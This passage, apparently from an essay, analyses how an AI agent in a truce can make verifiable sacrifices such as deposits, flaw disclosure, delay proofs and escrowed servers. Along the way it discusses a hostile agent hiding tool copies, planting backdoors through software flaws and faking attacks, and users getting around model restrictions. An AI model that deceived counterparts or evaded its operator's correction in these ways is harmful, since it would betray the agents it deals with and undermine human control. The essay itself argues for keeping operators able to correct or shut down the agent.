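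Williamson also discusses arbitrators who know the business, and arrangements in which both sides have something to lose. For instance, B could put up its own deposit and forfeit it if the judge rejects its accusation. Suppose a false accusation has a 30% chance of winning B the full $60,000. B would expect to gain $18,000 and lose the $8,000 truce, so a deposit of a little over $14,000 would make lying unprofitable.

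Another possibility is a pledge that nobody can collect. A could adapt its booking system to work closely with B's, spending money it would recover only if the truce lasted. B can't collect that money, so it has no reason to falsely claim that A broke the truce. However, once A has spent the money, B could demand concessions by threatening to end the arrangement.

### Disclosing a secret

Copying makes it hard to prove that a secret has been deleted, but it also makes disclosure irreversible. Once an agent has told someone a secret, it can't undo that by restoring a backup.

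A should disclose a secret that it would need for an attack, so that a hostile A loses more than an honest A would. Many secrets don't meet this condition. For example, if A publishes a pricing method worth $15,000, it loses the same amount whether it is honest or hostile, so the disclosure is another sunk cost.

Suppose A's disruption tool exploits a flaw in B's software. A tells B about the flaw, and B tests and repairs it. Every copy of the tool then stops working, including hidden backups and copies A has sold. B can check the repair itself without searching A's machines. If that flaw was the only way to attack, a hostile A has lost $50,000, while an honest A has lost only whatever legitimate use it had for the flaw. B should also check for a backdoor that A might have installed through the flaw before revealing it, since the repair wouldn't remove it.

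A should tell B before it tells the public, because repairs can be slow. When Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities, over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. The model could also turn publicly known flaws that were not yet widely patched into working attacks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, and a series of outages that month suggested that rushed patches were breaking things. If A published a flaw before B had time to repair it, others could use it to attack B.

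### When the next flaw is cheap

When a hostile A discloses a flaw, it loses only what it would spend to find another. That price has fallen sharply. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that searched the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for flaws that let someone with limited access take full control of a computer. In one run costing $1.2 million, the system confirmed 948 such flaws and generated patches. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the agents built working attacks for these flaws for roughly $1,280 each.

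If A could replace a disclosed flaw at that price, it would spend $1,280 and still make $48,720 from the attack. B can't apply this figure directly to its own software, because it is an average from a huge search of one very large program, and all the flaws found there require some access to the machine beforehand. A small, well-tested booking system might have few flaws left, and finding the next one could cost far more.

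Skill is also less of a barrier than it was. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress add-on that more than 40,000 websites used.

A secret flaw can lose its value even if A says nothing. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws. A hostile A might therefore offer B a flaw that was about to become worthless anyway.

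On the other hand, different models seem to find different flaws. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security vendor Echo had three AI models examine the same versions of three open-source projects. Of the 121 potential flaws left after Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, one was found by all three models, 20 by two, and each of the other 100 by only one. A flaw that A keeps secret may therefore stay secret for a long time, and giving it up may be a real loss.

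But the same result is bad news for B. If the software had only a few flaws, three thorough searches would probably have found many of the same ones. The small overlap suggests that many flaws remain, and that A could find some of them by switching to another model. This isn't conclusive, because the three models may be good at spotting different things, but B shouldn't assume that the flaw A disclosed was the last.

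B could search its own software with several models before the truce and repair the flaws they find. Once finding another flaw would cost A more than $50,000, A's disclosure of the last one it holds becomes a strong signal. A can also reduce the deposit it needs by giving an independent monitor access to its activity logs. If that access raises the chance of proving an attack from 60% to 80%, the deposit can fall from $83,333 to $62,500.

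### Waiting

Twenty copies can do 20 jobs at once, but they can't make time pass faster, so A could sacrifice time and prove it with a verifiable delay function. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a calculation that takes a set number of steps in sequence and has only one acceptable answer, which anyone can check quickly. Extra processors shouldn't make the calculation significantly faster.

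In one common design, the solver squares a number, divides the result by a very large number, keeps the remainder, and repeats the process on that remainder, perhaps billions of times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so A can't divide the chain among its copies. It can still run 20 chains side by side, one for each counterpart. If a fast enough machine costs $4 an hour, a 30-day chain costs $2,880 and 20 of them cost $57,600, far less than the $1,000,000 that a hostile A could make by attacking all 20 counterparts.

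Faster machines also make waiting time easier to fake. Boneh and colleagues point out that a tenfold speed advantage would ruin any attempt to use these functions to prove how old a record is, because a cheat could make a recent record look ten times its age. With the same advantage, A could finish a 30-day chain in three days and claim to have waited a month.

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, treat beating the delay as a business decision. Their setting is blockchains that use delay functions to produce random numbers nobody can predict or manipulate. An attacker whose machine is δ times as fast as an honest one finishes a delay of T in T/δ. If the machine costs c per unit of time and the attacker would gain V by finishing early, the attack is profitable when

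V > cT/δ.

An analysis based on realistic cloud prices and estimates of what attackers could gain found that many proposed delays of a few seconds are too short to make attacks unprofitable.

Some delay functions are also less sequential than their designers assumed. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) examines designs that repeatedly take roots in a finite number system. For a function called MinRoot, the paper's fastest method would cut each root from 256 steps to 6, but it needs around 25 quadrillion processors. A second method needs about 34 million processors and gives a 3.7-fold speedup. It isn't clear that anyone could build either. The blockchain projects Ethereum and Filecoin still put their plans for such a function on hold, even though a specialized chip for it already existed.

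Even a perfect delay function would add little here, because B has a clock. If B wants A to wait 30 days, it can withhold trust for 30 days. Proof of the delay is useful mainly to someone who wasn't watching when the wait began.

Waiting also has to cost a hostile A more than an honest one, and usually it doesn't. If a year-long truce starts 30 days late, an honest A loses about $1,600 of its $20,000, while a hostile A can still make its $50,000 afterwards. Waiting works if the opportunity to attack will soon disappear. For example, if a hostile A wants to capture Christmas bookings, B can offer to begin the truce in January.

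### Destroying hardware or handing something over

A could destroy a server in front of B. This is easier to check than a deletion, and neither A nor its copies can duplicate the hardware. But it doesn't remove A's ability to attack if A can rent a similar machine. Suppose the attack needs 100 hours on a processor that rents for $4 an hour. A hostile A could destroy a $15,000 server, pay $400 in rent, and still make a net profit of $34,600. An honest A would lose the same $15,000 on the server. B should also check the server's resale value, because A may have been about to replace it.

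Destroying hardware works better when the hardware holds something that exists nowhere else. Some security devices create a secret key internally and never release it. If an attack on B requires that key, destroying the device takes the key away from all 20 copies. B would still have to make sure the service wouldn't issue A a new key.

A can hand over an ordinary key and keep a copy, so B has to cancel the key as well. Giving up an account is more convincing if somebody else keeps the record. Suppose A could disrupt B only by making thousands of fake bookings, which requires registration as a wholesaler. A could surrender its registration, and it would lose almost nothing if an honest A never makes bulk bookings. The sacrifice lasts until A, or any agent it could hire, can register again.

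If A transfers an account to someone instead of closing it, B should approve the recipient, who might otherwise be an accomplice or A itself under another name. An honest A also takes a risk, since the new owner may misuse the account or demand money for its return. A and B can reduce both risks by sharing control, for example by requiring approval from two of three parties: A, B and a neutral company. A then can't use the account for an attack unless one of the others agrees, and B can't seize it alone.

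### What states could pledge

Patell and Guest wrote about states, but their proposals raise practical problems that also apply to A and B. First, escrow stops deterring an attack when the holder returns the assets. An aggressor can behave well until then and attack immediately afterwards, so B should restore its guard before A gets its deposit back.

To avoid this, Patell and Guest suggest pledging something that a country can leave in escrow indefinitely and keep using. The United States could house AI chips somewhere it has little control and operate them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. Similarly, A could move servers worth $60,000 to a data centre that has agreed to seize them after an attack. An honest A would lose hardly anything because it could keep using the servers, while a hostile A would lose $60,000 worth of equipment even if it rented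 replacements.

An aggressor might also steal its assets back. Patell and Guest partly address this by having the holder destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack, so the aggressor must strike its victim and the holder at the same time. A is good at disrupting computer systems, so B should choose a holder that A would find hard to disrupt. A fixed deposit may also become too small because of the power shift problem. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it over time, or pledging things that powerful AI wouldn't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.

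*Automatic degradation* needs no outside holder. If a mechanism detects that a country has launched a first strike, it locks or destroys some of that country's assets, for instance by cutting the power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. For A, the equivalent might be a marketplace that freezes its account for six months when an agreed monitor reports an attack. If A earns $10,000 a month there, the freeze would cost it $60,000.

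A would lose just as much from a false alarm, so B could hurt A by staging an attack on itself. The parties could let someone stop the penalty, but a hostile A might exploit that. A could also build up a second account before attacking. Patell and Guest see the same weakness when the parties are states, which could train new AI systems that the mechanism doesn't cover.

A penalty of this kind can prevent an attack without showing who is trustworthy. In Patell and Guest's basic model, aggressive and restrained states both accept the penalty to avoid a war, so the rival learns nothing about which kind it faces. But neither kind attacks if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from attacking.

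Foreclosure guarantees go further by removing the option to attack. Patell and Guest distinguish AI systems that lack a dangerous capability from systems that have it but refuse to use it, even for their operator. Both are hard to guarantee. Users can often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. The rival also needs to know that there is no secret, unrestricted system. A restricted system may still contribute to research that leads to a weapon, or help build an unrestricted successor. A has the same problem if it gives up its disruption tool but can still program.

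Patell and Guest also discuss *active shields*, weapons that can fire only after an attack on their owner. Such a weapon has to recognize an attack, but the owner might fake one to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A weapon that can't operate outside a certain area is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Limiting A's tool to A's own booking system is this simpler kind of restriction.

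### When A needs it back

A's irreversible sacrifice may turn out to be a mistake, because B or a third agent might attack after A has given up its only means of defence.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an honest A will need its disruption tool to prevent a loss of $300,000. If A has given up the tool permanently, this risk costs A $15,000 on average. That leaves only $5,000 of the truce's value, and if the chance were 10%, A would refuse the truce. A deposit is much less dangerous because A could use the tool in an emergency, forfeit $60,000, and still avoid the $300,000 loss. At a 5% chance, the forfeit costs A $3,000 on average, plus $3,000 in interest.

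This flexibility is also a weakness for B, because A can still attack if it is willing to lose the deposit. The contract could return A's deposit if B attacked first, but then the judge would have to decide who attacked first, and a hostile A might fake an attack by B. B may prefer a permanent sacrifice if it can't be sure how much A would gain by attacking.

Some mistakes affect other people. If A publishes a flaw that also exists in a hospital's software, it can't take the information back when someone points this out. Patell and Guest raise a broader concern about guarantees that an AI system would pass on to all its successors. To make these last, developers would have to weaken people's ability to change the system's goals, an ability many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. The same technology could also lock in badly or maliciously chosen principles.

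A's operator should therefore keep the power to correct A or shut it down, even if that makes A less predictable to B. The operator could then also order an attack, so B should make sure the operator would bear the loss. It is safer for A to give up one specific way of attacking B, for a limited time where possible, than to make itself impossible to change.

### The candidates compared

The table assumes that A takes the precautions described above, such as making a separate deposit for each counterpart.

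| Sacrifice | Can A's copies undo it? | Can A reuse it with others? | Can B see it? | Does it cost a hostile A more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit forfeited after an attack | No | No, if the holder confirms that only B has a claim | Yes, but B also has to be able to prove an attack | Yes, if it is large enough |
| Servers or accounts that a third party can seize or freeze | No, but A may have others | Yes, unless each counterpart has its own claim | Yes, if the third party confirms it | Yes, if A can't easily replace the income or equipment |
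| Telling B about a flaw | No, once B repairs it | Only with users of the same software, who also have to repair it | Yes | Yes, if another flaw would be expensive to find |
| Publishing a trade secret | No | Yes | Yes, but its value is uncertain | Usually not |
| Proof of elapsed time | No, but they can run many chains at once | No, if B sets the challenge | Yes, but fast machines can exaggerate the time | Only if the chance to attack will soon pass |
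| Destroyed hardware | No, but A may be able to rent more | Yes | Yes | Only if the attack needs that hardware |
| Key or registration that someone else cancels | No, unless A can get another | Only where the attack needs the same access | Yes, if B or the issuer confirms it | Yes, if the attack needs it |
| Deleted tool | Yes, if any copy survives | Yes | No, B can't rule out hidden copies | Only if A can't cheaply replace the tool |
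| Burned computing power | No | No, if B sets the challenge | B sees the work but not what A paid | No, and it may cost less |
| Burned money | No | No, if the transaction names B | Yes | No |
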